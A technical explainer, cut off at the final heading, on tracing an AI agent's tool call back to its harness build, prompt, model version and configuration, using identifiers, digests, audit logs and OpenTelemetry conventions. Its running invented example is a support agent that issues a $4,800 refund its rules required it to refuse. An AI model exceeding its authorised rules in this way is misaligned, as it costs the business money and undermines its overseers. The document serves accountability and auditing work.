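# Identifying the code behind an AI agent's tool call: names, identifiers and audit trails

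## How an agent's tool call is decided, carried out and logged

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and other software to carry them out. It might refund a customer, delete a file or query a database. Each action starts with a tool call, a structured request from the model for a program to run a named function with given arguments. When an agent does something it should not, somebody has to work out what happened from the logs. The logs usually record the tool, the time and some name or credential for the caller, but they often omit which program, prompt and model version produced the request.

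Accountability for an agent's action means being able to establish afterwards what acted, under whose authority it acted, and who can correct it. Older definitions from computer security cover part of this. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines accountability as the property that allows an entity's actions to be traced uniquely to that entity, and lists fault isolation and recovery after the event among its uses. Another entry in the glossary covers tracing activity to individuals, who may then be held responsible for it. The two definitions mean nearly the same thing for a person at a keyboard, but they differ for an agent, because a manager or company is responsible for the action while the fault to be isolated is in software.

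*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability from auditability, and calls a system auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. The paper describes responsibility as a chain from user to agent to skill (a packaged ability that an agent can load) to tool to service. Much of the difficulty lies in the agent link, because "agent" covers several parts that a company can change separately.

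### A refund that the agent should have refused

In this invented example, a retailer runs a support agent under the agent name "support-router". The agent refunds $4,800 on a claim that the retailer's rules required it to refuse.

Twelve configurations of the agent are live at the time. The retailer has three builds of the harness, the program around the model that builds the model's prompt, reads its output, applies rules and runs the tool calls. Each build runs with either of two prompts and either of two model versions. All twelve configurations have the same agent name and the same agent version string, 1.0.0, which changes only when a developer updates it, and nobody has. They also share one OAuth client, a single registration with the server that grants access to the refund system. Each harness build does have its own release number, separate from the agent version string.

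The investigator therefore starts with a candidate set of the twelve configurations consistent with the logs. Facts that all twelve share, such as the agent name, don't narrow the set. The retailer needs to identify the one configuration responsible because the repair depends on the fault. A missing check in a harness build requires a patch, a vague prompt needs rewriting, and a model version that misapplies the refund rules should perhaps be replaced with the previous one. The retailer also needs to know which configuration was responsible so that it can find the other refunds that configuration issued.

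### From the customer's message to the refund

The customer's message first reaches the harness, which combines it with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier conversation and the tool definitions, and sends all of this to the model. A tool definition gives a function's name, a description of when to use it and a schema for its arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these definitions go into the system message, so the model receives them as prompt text. Editing a tool's description can therefore change what the agent does, just as editing the prompt can. The harness also sends settings such as `tool_choice`, which can leave the model free to call any tool or none, require it to call a tool, or force it to call a particular function. The set of tools can change during a conversation, because newer OpenAI models can search for more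 tools and load them.

At this point the harness is the only program in the chain that has everything an investigator would later want: its own build, the prompt text, the tool definitions, the settings and the model version it requested. The developer chooses which of these the harness logs.

The model then returns one or more tool calls. For the refund, the tool call might contain the function name `issue_refund`, an amount and an order number, plus an id that links the later result to this request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, explains that the model runs nothing itself. The company that hosts the model can log the prompt it received and the tool call the model returned. It does not have the code behind the tool, because the developer sends only the schema and, later, the result. It also cannot see what the harness does between the tool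 call and the result.

Ordinary code in the harness then reads the function name and arguments. This code is the place for rules, such as one requiring a person to approve refunds above a set limit. It may also supply values that the model never produced. When the application already has the order number from an earlier step, OpenAI recommends that the model call a refund function that takes no arguments and that the code pass in the number. The harness could therefore cause a refund on the wrong order. A log that holds only the final arguments does not show whether the model or the harness supplied them.

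The harness next sends the call and a credential to a tool server, the program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls. The tool server can log the function, the arguments, the time, the credential and the outcome. It does not need the prompt and normally never receives it. It can log the model version and the harness build only if the harness sends them.

A refund usually also goes through a payment service, which keeps its own log. Stripe is one such service, and its *View API request logs* lists the filters customers can use to search the log, including date, status, method, endpoint, IP address, error type and API version. The API version is the version of Stripe's interface, not of the agent. A "source" filter separates API requests from changes made in Stripe's web dashboard. This would rule out a clerk working in the dashboard, but not one who clicked a button in the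 retailer's own app, because that click also reaches Stripe as an API request. According to Stripe's *How Workbench works*, the source in the error view of Workbench, the newer log tool, is the caller's user agent, a line of text in which the calling program describes itself. None of the filters in *View API request logs* concerns a prompt, a model or an agent build.

The harness labels the result with the id of the tool call, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes as the key for matching the two. It then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes its reply. The $4,800 refund may therefore be the fourth or fifth call in a run, and the input that produced it included the results of earlier calls, such as a lookup of the purchase date.

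Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers instead of the developer's machines, sometimes several times within a single request. The harness usually receives a record of these calls after they finish, and its log of them is a copy of what Anthropic reported.

### Why "what decided?" has several answers

If the retailer had used an ordinary program for refunds, the build number and the line comparing the purchase date with the refund window would answer the question. The agent's choice instead came from a model processing a particular text under particular settings, so there is no such line to point to. The program running the model could still have blocked the result.

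*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines an agent as "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything except the model as harness, including prompts, control flow, the choice of model and settings such as temperature (how random the model's output is). Anthropic similarly says that testing "an agent" means testing the harness and the model together. An investigator needs a finer division, because a developer can change the harness build, prompts, tool definitions, settings or model version without changing the other four. It helps to use "harness" for the program alone and "deciding code" for the combination of all five that produced a tool call.

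Even when the model stays fixed, the harness controls how the tools appear to the model, what stays in its context, how errors come back and when the agent retries or stops (*Finding the Right Fit*, 2026). The measured effect of changing the harness varies by model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five harnesses for compliance with banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each pairing. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewing step and 82.1% in one where it could reach the policy only by searching for it. Another, deepseek-v4.1-flash, showed no detectable difference between harnesses. The variation in harness effect across models fell short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the pattern is only suggestive.

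Average scores can also hide differences in individual cases, which are what an investigator cares about. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a Qwen model worked through the same 570 cases three times in each of two harnesses. When a case counts as a success if at least two of the three runs succeeded, the harnesses produced different results on 134 cases, or 23.5%. Of these, 75 succeeded only in the first harness and 59 only in the second, so most of the disagreement cancels out in the overall score. Some of the disagreement must be chance, because a model's output varies between runs even when nothing else changes, and the comparison does not show how much. Still, similar overall scores for the retailer's three harness builds would be weak evidence that all three would have treated the $4,800 claim alike.

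The best-documented real example comes from a company examining its own product. In March and April 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which touched the API or the layer that runs the models:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers, from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
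- On March 26 a new harness feature went out with a bug. It should have cleared old reasoning from the conversation once, after an hour's idleness. Instead it did so on every later turn, so the agent went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness and odd tool choices. The fix came on April 10.
- On April 16 the company added a system prompt instruction that capped text between tool calls at 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

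A log with only the agent's name and the model version would have shown nothing unusual in any of these weeks. A harness build number would have helped with the bug, although only sessions that had sat idle for an hour were affected. The build number would have helped less with the effort setting, which users could change themselves. The changes reached different portions of the traffic on different dates, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug, even with full access to its own code and engineers who knew it. This would be much harder for an outside auditor, or for a retailer that buys its support agent from a vendor.

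Identifying what decided on a tool call is even harder when one agent hands work to others. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system for checking the identity of applicants for consumer credit in the United States. One agent fetches documents, another draws conclusions from them, and an orchestrating agent assembles the outcome. Each has its own deciding code. US law entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the rejection, so the lender has to know what each document contributed. The paper reports that logging the model calls was not enough to show this, and that the messages between agents had to be recorded too.

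### Four logs without a common key

By the time the $4,800 has left the account, at least four programs have logged something: the chat interface, the harness, the tool server and the payment service. *The Audit Trail Mismatch*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes what tends to happen next, using the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report. The chat log has a turn ID, the harness log a request ID, the tool's log a correlation ID and the email provider's log a message ID. Because no two logs share a key, engineers have to match records by user or customer account and approximate time, with clocks that differ by several hundred milliseconds. The example is a practitioner's composite rather than measured data, but it fits the mechanics described above. The id on a tool call links the model's request to the harness's result, and other systems don't receive it unless a developer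 passes it on.

Wong and Chen (2026) explain in *ExecWeave* why matching by time is unsafe. Agents run concurrently, sub-agents overlap, and several may share one process. A busy support agent could easily have two refund conversations open in the same second. They argue that a false match can do more damage than an "unknown", because it attributes one agent's action to another. Their tool links an agent's command to a process on the machine only when exactly one observed process fits. Even this rule failed in their tests when evidence was missing, because a wrong process could be the only remaining candidate if the true one had left no trace.

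Guda and colleagues had the same problem in production. Their tool-call logs were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from an applicant's case number could not trace the calls behind the decision. They then changed the interface of every tool so that each call carried the case number, and they report that internal audit could afterwards reconstruct the chain of calls for any case. Their account has not been independently verified, though their admission of the earlier failure is more persuasive because it concerns their own system.

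A shared case number would take the retailer's investigator from the refund to the right conversation, but it would not by itself narrow down the twelve configurations. In Guda and colleagues' algorithm, the entry for a completed tool call contains the case number, the tool, the policy version and digests of the input and output (short values computed from the exact bytes), but no field for a harness build or a model version. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide from those records whether the system followed the rule, however many events they contain. Suppose the retailer had allowed only its newest harness build to issue refunds above $1,000. Without a build number in any of its logs, it could not tell from them whether the $4,800 refund broke that rule, even if the logs were perfectly joined.

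## Names, identifiers, versions and instances

The retailer's logs contained the correct agent name, version string and credential. The investigator could not use them to tell the twelve configurations apart because nobody had designed any of the three to refer to a configuration. Agent logs regularly contain seven kinds of value, and each refers to something different.

| Value | What it refers to | Who assigns it | Where it is unique | What can change while it stays the same |
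|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent name | Any agent with that label | A developer | Nowhere for certain | Everything, including which agent it means |
| Agent identifier | One agent, as its owner counts agents | A registry, a platform or the owner | Within the assigner's own scope | Harness, prompts, tools, settings, model |
| Version string | A release, as the developer counts releases | A developer or a build script | At best, among one agent's releases | Anything edited without a new version |
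| Instance identifier | One running copy | The platform that starts the copy | On that platform | The conversation, and the configuration if the copy reloads its files |
| Session identifier | One conversation or task | The harness or chat service | In that service | The running copy that serves it, and so the deciding code |
| Credential | The holder of certain permissions | The server that issues it | At that server | The program that presents it |
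| Digest | The exact bytes of one or more files | Nobody, because a program computes it | Everywhere, in practice | Anything outside those bytes |

An agent name and an agent identifier can look alike in a log, but whoever issues an identifier commits to not giving it to another agent. The retailer's marketing team could call its own agent "support-router", but a registry that has issued `agent-0417` to the refund agent will not issue it again. This commitment applies only within a particular scope. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates local identifiers, which distinguish AI systems within one domain, from global ones, which work from anywhere on the internet. It classes OAuth client identifiers as local because they have meaning only to the server that issued them.

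"Instance" has two meanings in the literature. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use it for roughly one chat session with one user, and regenerating a reply creates a new instance. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the configured agent from the "workload", a running process or container, and note that one configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. The simplest choice is to call the running copy an instance and the conversation a session. They need separate names because a customer who returns after lunch may continue the same session on a different instance with a newer harness build.

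A credential establishes what a caller may do, but not what the caller is. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that when an agent uses a person's credential, no downstream log can distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The practice is common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys (secret strings that admit any program presenting them), and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

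A digest identifies exactly the bytes it was computed from and nothing else, so anyone who relies on one needs to know which files it covers. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines, computes a digest over a model's weights, template, system prompt and parameters. Azarang (2026) notes in *From Traceability to Justifiability* that this digest leaves out the serving configuration.

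### Five tests for an identifier

People who archive software worked on this problem before agents were common. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, held more than 27 billion unique files by December 2025, according to *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026). Di Cosmo, Gruenpeter and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Referencing Source Code Artifacts*, set out the properties that references to such files need. Their list, adapted to agents, gives five tests:

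- Within a stated scope, one value refers to one thing. Even well-run systems slip here. The DOI system, which numbers scholarly articles, has an official list of conflicting DOIs, because uniqueness depends on administrators taking care.
- The value goes on referring to the same thing over time, including after the thing has gone. A customer may dispute a refund months after the retailer has retired the agent.
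- The value has a fixed link to contents, so that anyone who holds both the value and the files can check that they match.
- The value resists forgery. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks: altering an ID in transit, inventing an ID in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong instance.
- People can look the value up. An investigator needs to get from the value to the agent or files, and sometimes from the files back to the value.

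An agent name fails the first test, uniqueness, and all the others too. An agent identifier from a well-kept registry is unique, stable and can be looked up, but it has no fixed link to the agent's contents. A digest is tied to the contents, and anyone with the files can recompute it, but it changes whenever the agent does. A digest can also be traced back to the files only if somebody has kept them.

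Neither an agent identifier nor a digest prevents forgery on its own. Constructing a second file with the same digest is very hard, but any program can copy a file's digest into a log entry without running that file. Ruling out such a false entry takes evidence from outside the program.

The usual scholarly identifiers are poorly suited to identifying an object by its contents. Di Cosmo and colleagues compared five systems, including DOIs, and found that only one, a variant called VDOI, offered a way to verify that an object matched its label. None let a user find the label from the object. They attribute this to the systems' purpose, which is to name anything, including people and organizations, which have no bytes from which to compute an identifier.

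### Why a record needs two values

The stability test and the contents test conflict, and the conflict is a matter of logic. The argument has three premises:

1. After an incident, people need to follow one agent through its edits. The retailer wants every refund the agent issued this year, the team that owns it and the permissions to suspend. Only a value that is the same before and after an edit allows this.
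2. People also need to tell the agent's configurations apart, in order to repair the right one and find the other refunds it issued. Only a value that differs before and after every edit allows this.
3. Developers edit agents.

Suppose an edit changes an agent's configuration from *c* to *c′*. A value *v* that follows the agent across the edit must satisfy *v*(*c*) = *v*(*c′*), but one that tells the two configurations apart must satisfy *v*(*c*) ≠ *v*(*c′*). No value satisfies both, so a record that serves both purposes needs two values.

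The second premise is the most open to question, because a record could perhaps ignore trivial edits, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which edits are trivial. For example, Anthropic's cap on text between tool calls limited only length, yet it lowered performance on one evaluation.

A single string can contain both values, as in `agent-0417@9f2c`, where the second part is a shortened digest. Software still has to compare the two parts separately.

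Di Cosmo and colleagues reach the same conclusion for source code. A software project is a human undertaking with no bytes of its own, so it needs an assigned name, while each file it produces can have an identifier computed from its contents. An agent resembles a project in this respect, because its owner, purpose and permissions persist when its prompt changes.

*Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) builds the separation into a data model. Every prompt, tool or agent has a lasting `item_id`. Any change to its content creates a new, unchangeable revision with its own `revision_id` and digest, and each record of a running agent links to the exact revision that the agent came from. A "release baseline" lists the revisions that make up a system. Quessadda-Vial tested the model on configurations from three agent frameworks. The test shows that the model can describe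 these configurations, but not yet that it helps in an investigation.

### Could a careful version string do the job?

A version string such as "support-router 2.4.1" can distinguish the twelve configurations as well as a digest would, provided the number changes with every edit. The name stays the same throughout. Many engineers would therefore reply that a team that raises the number on every edit doesn't need digests. This is much stronger as practical advice than as a reply to the argument above, which it doesn't refute because the name and the number are two values.

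Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 delivery platforms, 27 of them for serving models or running agents. Of those 27, 16 record most or all of an agent's configuration by default as a fixed version with a number or name. Anthropic's managed agents, for instance, have one counter that covers model, instructions, tools and skills. The platform raises the counter automatically, so a developer cannot forget to do it, and an investigator inside the company can look up version 14 and read what it contained. None of the 47 platforms produces a digest of the whole configuration by default.

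The weakness lies in changes that happen outside the numbered set. Azarang gives several examples:

- Google's Vertex AI keeps fixed revisions of an agent, but the revisions contain storage addresses instead of the files themselves.
- On Vercel, a hosting platform, a team's routing rules can change which model answers without any new deployment.
- Dify, a tool for building agents, lets users delete old versions, after which the number leads nowhere.

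Azarang examined one company's delivery pipeline in which the release label was wrong for twelve releases in a row, while every digest in the same manifest was correct. Azarang also cites a finding that on the largest public model registry, neither the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of changes to model weights. Anyone can upload to that registry, so the figure is weak evidence of what a disciplined team could achieve. The twelve mislabelled releases are better evidence because that company had built careful records.

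The survey is a single-author preprint that covers what platforms document, which may differ from what they do. Its two rounds of grading agreed on 78 of 108 main grades for the agent platforms and on 23 of 27 grades for digests. The round done without seeing the earlier grades found no platform that produced a digest by default.

Azarang also concedes that a digest of the source is enough to identify the whole configuration if a team fixes the model version, keeps its prompts in the source repository, uses tools that don't change and retrieves nothing at run time. A build script could put that digest into the version string, which would then pass the contents test, but only because it contained the digest.

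An automatic counter is enough for a company that trusts its platform and knows that nothing outside the counted set affects the agent, but it is not enough for an outsider. If a retailer buys its agent from a vendor and is told that "version 14" issued a refund, it cannot check the files that the vendor later produces. If the retailer had a digest in its own log from the day of the refund, it could at least check that the files match the digest.

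Version strings are worth keeping because digests have drawbacks. Adding a space changes the digest, and digests don't show which of two versions came first and are hard to discuss in a meeting. A digest can also cover too much, since test and production environments are supposed to differ in some settings. Azarang warns that a comparison of everything would report a break at every release.

### Counting the candidates

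The size of the candidate set measures how much uncertainty a record leaves. If the set holds *N* equally likely configurations, the uncertainty is log₂(*N*) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the set. For the twelve configurations left by the refund record, that is log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits.

| What the record holds besides the agent name, version 1.0.0 and client credential | Configurations left | Bits left |
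|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 3.6 |
| Model version | 6 | 2.6 |
| Digest of the prompt | 6 | 2.6 |
| Harness build number | 4 | 2.0 |
| Harness build number and model version | 2 | 1.0 |
| Digest of the whole configuration | 1 | 0 |

The table omits the instance identifier because its usefulness depends on another record. On its own, it rules out none of the twelve candidates. If the retailer also logged which configuration each running copy started with, and copies never reload their files, it narrows the twelve to one.

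Configurations are rarely equally likely. If one of the twelve handled 90% of refunds and the other eleven shared the rest evenly, the average uncertainty, weighted by those shares, would fall to about 0.8 bits. Guessing the common configuration would then usually be right, but it would be a poor guess for an unusual refund. Companies often try a new build on a small share of traffic first, so a rare configuration may well be the one with a new fault, which makes the plain count the safer measure for an investigation.

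The count is reliable only if it starts from a complete list of live configurations. If someone changed a prompt in production without telling anyone, the true configuration may be missing from the list, and the investigator could confidently settle on the wrong one. Even with the right configuration identified, the retailer would still have to find out whether the harness, the prompt or the model was at fault.

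### Hard cases

If a developer changes one sentence of the refund prompt in a web dashboard and leaves the version at 1.0.0, the agent is the same but its configuration is new, so the agent identifier should stay the same and the digest should change. The version string now refers to two different texts. If open sessions keep the old wording while new ones receive the edit, three prompts are in use. With three harness builds and two model versions, the candidate set grows from 12 to 18, and the original log would not show the increase.

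A digest of the settings file can miss a change in the deciding code when the developer uses a model alias, a name such as "latest" that the model's provider can point at a newer model. The file contains only the alias, so the file and its digest stay the same when the provider switches models. The harness can log the exact model version if the provider reports one with each response, but this is the provider's own label. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host other people's. None of them published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the documented one. For a hosted model, a customer's "digest of the whole configuration" is therefore usually computed from the model's name rather than the model itself.

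The refund agent might start a subagent to read a receipt and shut it down seconds later. If the subagent comes from a stored definition, that definition can have a lasting identifier that every subagent started from it can share. If the parent agent's model wrote the instructions on the spot, there is no lasting definition to identify, so the record needs an instance identifier for the subagent, a digest of the instructions it received and a link to the parent. Chan and colleagues propose such links between "ancestor" and "descendant" instances, but note that a user could evade them by copying text into a new session by hand.

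Suppose a vendor sells the same agent to two retailers, its tenants, who run it unchanged. Their digests are correctly identical because the deciding code is identical, so the record also needs an identifier for each deployment to show which retailer's money was paid out. That identifier must include the tenant if both retailers number their agents from one. If the configuration is faulty, the vendor can search for the shared digest and warn every other customer using it.

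The hardest case is an agent that rewrites its own instructions. Otsuka and colleagues mention OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose `SOUL.md` file holds its persistent values and goals. They class that file as changeable, along with prompts and credentials. After the first rewrite, a digest computed at deployment no longer matches the file. The harness would have to compute a new digest before each tool call and keep every earlier version of the file, because nobody can recover a text from its digest.

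The owner has to decide whether the rewritten agent is still the same agent, because a lasting identifier depends on what counts as one agent. If the digest covers an agent's running memory as well as its instructions, it may change on every turn. Every tool call would then have a different digest, so the digest could not be used to group them. It makes more sense to compute separate digests for the instructions and the memory.

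### What the published proposals would identify

The first detailed proposals focused on the agent in use and the people behind it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developers and deployer. Later that year, Chan and colleagues developed the idea into an ID with an identifier and a set of attributes, such as safety documentation or past incidents, much as an aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history. The identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The system part changes if the underlying model changes or someone fine-tunes it (trains it further). A saved session keeps its instance part when a user reloads it.

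Their aims went beyond finding faults. A service could use an ID to block a malfunctioning agent, or the police could use one to trace scam calls from a subagent to the person who started them. For the scam calls, they conclude that IDs might only save time compared with tracing internet addresses. In the refund case, the system part of the ID would distinguish the two model versions and reduce twelve configurations to six. Their rules for when a system needs a new identifier do not cover a change of harness build, and the system prompt is an optional attribute. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still requires an ID to identify at least the instance, and compares the ID to the process number that lets an operating system monitor or restrict one running program.

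Specialists in login and access systems have approached the question through credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls the client identifier uninformative and insufficient as an agent's identity. It recommends adding the model, version and capabilities, and logging both the person who authorized an action and the specific agent instance that performed it.

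*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) defines fields for similar ideas. It requires the agent's type, model, provider and instance identifier, but only recommends the model's version. It has no dedicated field for a prompt, a tool definition or a harness build, though it also recommends attestation evidence that could cover more. Its example model names are broad, such as "gpt-4". If the retailer's two model versions share such a name, the required fields would not rule out any of the twelve configurations unless the retailer could look up the instance.

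Proposals from 2026 call for finer distinctions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government, recommends persistent identifiers that distinguish individual instances, including identical peers and subagents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique, verifiable identifiers, with fresh attestation whenever an agent or its underlying model changes. This comes close to the two-value design, since the identifier can stay the same while the attestation is updated to match the contents.

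Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, ask for a unique, persistent identifier in every audit log entry, cryptographically linked to the model version and deployment configuration. This could mean two things. An identifier derived from the configuration changes with every edit, so it does not persist. An identifier linked to the configuration by a separate signed statement can persist, but a log entry that holds only this identifier does not show which configuration was in force at the time. To find out, an auditor would also need a digest of the configuration in the entry, or a reliable history of the links with exact times.

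Identifying instances can reduce the privacy of the people who use them. Chan and colleagues warn that services could record an agent's ID across interactions, as cookies record a person's browsing. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) adds that an agent's requests may reveal what its user was trying to achieve and under what constraints. A configuration digest doesn't single out any customer when thousands run the same files, but the digest of an assistant with one person's private instructions could be used to track that person.

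## What OpenTelemetry records about the agent behind a tool call

Most of the proposed agent IDs are not yet in use, but many companies already collect telemetry, the records that programs emit about their own running, in a shared format maintained by the open-source project OpenTelemetry. The basic record is the span, which contains the start and end times of one operation, whether it failed, and a set of named values called attributes. All the spans for one request share a trace ID. Every span after the first also has the ID of its parent, the span for the operation that started it. These links join the spans into a tree called a trace.

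Monitoring products can read each other's spans only if the programs that emit those spans use the same attribute names. OpenTelemetry publishes lists of agreed names, called semantic conventions. The names for generative AI begin with `gen_ai.`.

### How the refund appears in a trace

In its spring 2026 text, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines two spans for agents. A `create_agent` span records the setting up of an agent, usually on a remote service that stores it, and an `invoke_agent` span records one run. A companion document, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, defines an `execute_tool` span for carrying out one tool call and a separate span for each request to a model. The retailer's refund might leave this trace:

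```
POST /support-chat
└── invoke_agent support-router
    ├── chat model-a
    ├── execute_tool look_up_order
    ├── chat model-a
    └── execute_tool issue_refund
```

The second `chat` span covers the model request that produced the refund call. There is no `create_agent` span because the retailer's harness sets up the agent in its own memory.

Each attribute has a requirement level. The code that emits spans, called instrumentation, must always include a Required attribute, and must include a Conditionally Required one when a stated condition holds. It should normally include a Recommended attribute, and it omits an Opt-In attribute unless a user turns it on. The three attributes that describe an agent's identity are all Conditionally Required on the `invoke_agent` span:

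| Attribute | Definition | Condition | Examples in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The unique identifier of the agent | If applicable | `asst_5j66UpCpwteGg4YSxUnt7lPY` |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | A human-readable name provided by the application | When available | `Math Tutor`, `Fiction Writer` |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The version of the agent | When available | `1.0.0`, `2025-05-01` |

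OpenTelemetry does not define when an identifier is "applicable". The example looks like an ID from OpenAI's Assistants API, which the same text lists among remote agent services. A remote service has to issue IDs so that customers can refer to the agents they have stored there. An agent that runs inside the application's process, such as one built with the LangChain or CrewAI frameworks, needs no such ID and usually has none. The retailer's harness can therefore omit `gen_ai.agent.id` and still follow the conventions.

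A developer may invent a value for `gen_ai.agent.id`, but the definition does not specify where the ID must be unique or whether it must change when the agent is edited. The definition of `gen_ai.agent.version` does not specify which parts of an agent a version must cover, so the retailer's twelve configurations can all report version 1.0.0 and still comply.

### What the tool span omits

The `execute_tool` span has one Required attribute, the operation name. The tool's name, description and type are Recommended, as is the tool call's ID. The arguments and result are Opt-In. The span's attribute table has no attribute for the agent, the model or the conversation.

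With default settings, the refund's own span records that `issue_refund` ran, when it ran and its call ID. It omits the $4,800 because the amount is an argument, and these settings leave arguments out.

Leaving the agent's name off child spans saves storage, and an investigator can still find the name on the parent span as long as they have the whole tree of spans.

### A standard still in development

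The attribute names have changed often and may change again. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, vendors invented their own names in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry formed a working group. The group's first versions, in mid-2024, did not cover tools or agents. Version 1.37 added a structured format for messages in mid-2025. Greptime (2026) lists later additions, including details of tool calls in 1.38, the Model Context Protocol in 1.39 and separate spans for remote and in-process agent runs in 1.41.

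OpenTelemetry then moved the generative-AI conventions out of its main collection into a new repository, `semantic-conventions-genai`. Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to 5 May 2026. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now only directs readers there. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the attribute list in the main collection, still defines the agent ID, name and version in the same words, but notes that each has moved. The last edition before the move still requires the agent ID on a remote run only "if applicable".

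Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to a new repository in June 2026, where they are labeled Development, the same status they had in the spring. The new repository had published no official release by 21 August. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrongly claims that the working group stabilized the conventions in June. Shah also presents `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although OpenTelemetry had replaced that attribute in version 1.37 and lists it as deprecated. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a product built around these conventions, but such a vendor would have more reason to overstate their maturity than to understate it.

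The names are still unsettled, so an investigator may find both old and new ones in use. OpenTelemetry says existing instrumentation should keep emitting the older names until a user switches to the new ones. Groves warns that mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard and no error message. An investigator searching for an agent's refunds could easily take an empty result as proof that the agent issued none.

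### Following the trace back to the agent

To identify the agent behind the `issue_refund` span, an investigator looks up the span's parent ID, finds the `invoke_agent` span and reads the agent's name and version. The spring text recommended recording `gen_ai.response.model`, the name of the model that answered, on both the agent span and the model-request span. The later edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* drops it from the span for remote agents, which makes sense because one run can use several models. To identify the model version, the investigator then has to find the `chat` span that produced the refund call.

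The call ID on the tool span should identify the model request that led to the tool call, because the same ID appears in the model's output. But recording outputs is Opt-In. Without them, the investigator has to infer the match from order and timing. This is easy in the trace above, where each step waits for the last, but much less reliable when an agent has several model requests running at once.

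Often the tree is missing or incomplete. Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save money. In the most common form of sampling, the program decides whether to keep a trace when the first span starts, before anyone can tell how the run will turn out. Sentry, another monitoring company, gives the example of an agent run with 11 spans, in which the decision for the opening web request applies to every span below it. If the retailer keeps 10% of its traces, there is a one-in-ten chance that it has the one for the $4,800 refund. If the same fault caused 40 other wrongful refunds, the retailer could expect to find traces for about four of them.

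Honeycomb's *Avoid Sampling Gen AI Telemetry* advises customers to keep all their generative-AI telemetry and sample the rest, on the grounds that AI traffic is usually a small share of the total. Honeycomb sells telemetry storage, so the advice suits its business. Sentry gives a better reason to keep all AI telemetry: an agent may choose different tools each time it runs, whereas two requests for the same web page are nearly identical.

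A trace also breaks when one program sends its trace ID to another and the second program ignores it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code passes its trace context to each shell command it runs, in a variable called `TRACEPARENT`, if a developer has turned on trace propagation. A script's spans can then appear under the tool call that started the script. However, an interactive Claude Code session ignores any `TRACEPARENT` it receives, so its spans begin a new trace with no link to whatever opened the session. Only runs started through Anthropic's Agent SDK or the `claude -p` command use the variable they receive. Anthropic still labels Claude Code's traces a beta feature, and they need an extra setting.

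Some instrumentation never produces the expected tree at all. Groves reviewed about a dozen libraries and frameworks as they stood in May 2026 and found large differences:

- OpenLIT, which otherwise follows the conventions closely, writes tool calls as attributes of the parent span. A search for `execute_tool` spans would find none.
- Langfuse and OpenInference convert `gen_ai.` names into their own, so the standard names disappear before the data reaches another product.
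- A library that wraps a framework can duplicate spans which the framework already emits, and one refund may then look like two.
- Code that companies write for themselves ranges from exact compliance to attributes named after internal jargon.

Groves calls the ranking personal, and several of these projects were changing quickly. His advice to inspect the raw spans instead of trusting a claim of compatibility doesn't depend on the ranking.

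In *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a maintainer of Drupal, the website-building software, describes a version of the problem in Drupal's own tagging scheme. Drupal's AI module linked related calls through tags with undocumented prefixes. Every dashboard had to parse the prefixes for itself, and one change introduced a new prefix that no existing dashboard could read. The maintainer proposed using OpenTelemetry's conversation ID instead.

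### Linking a harness to its tool server

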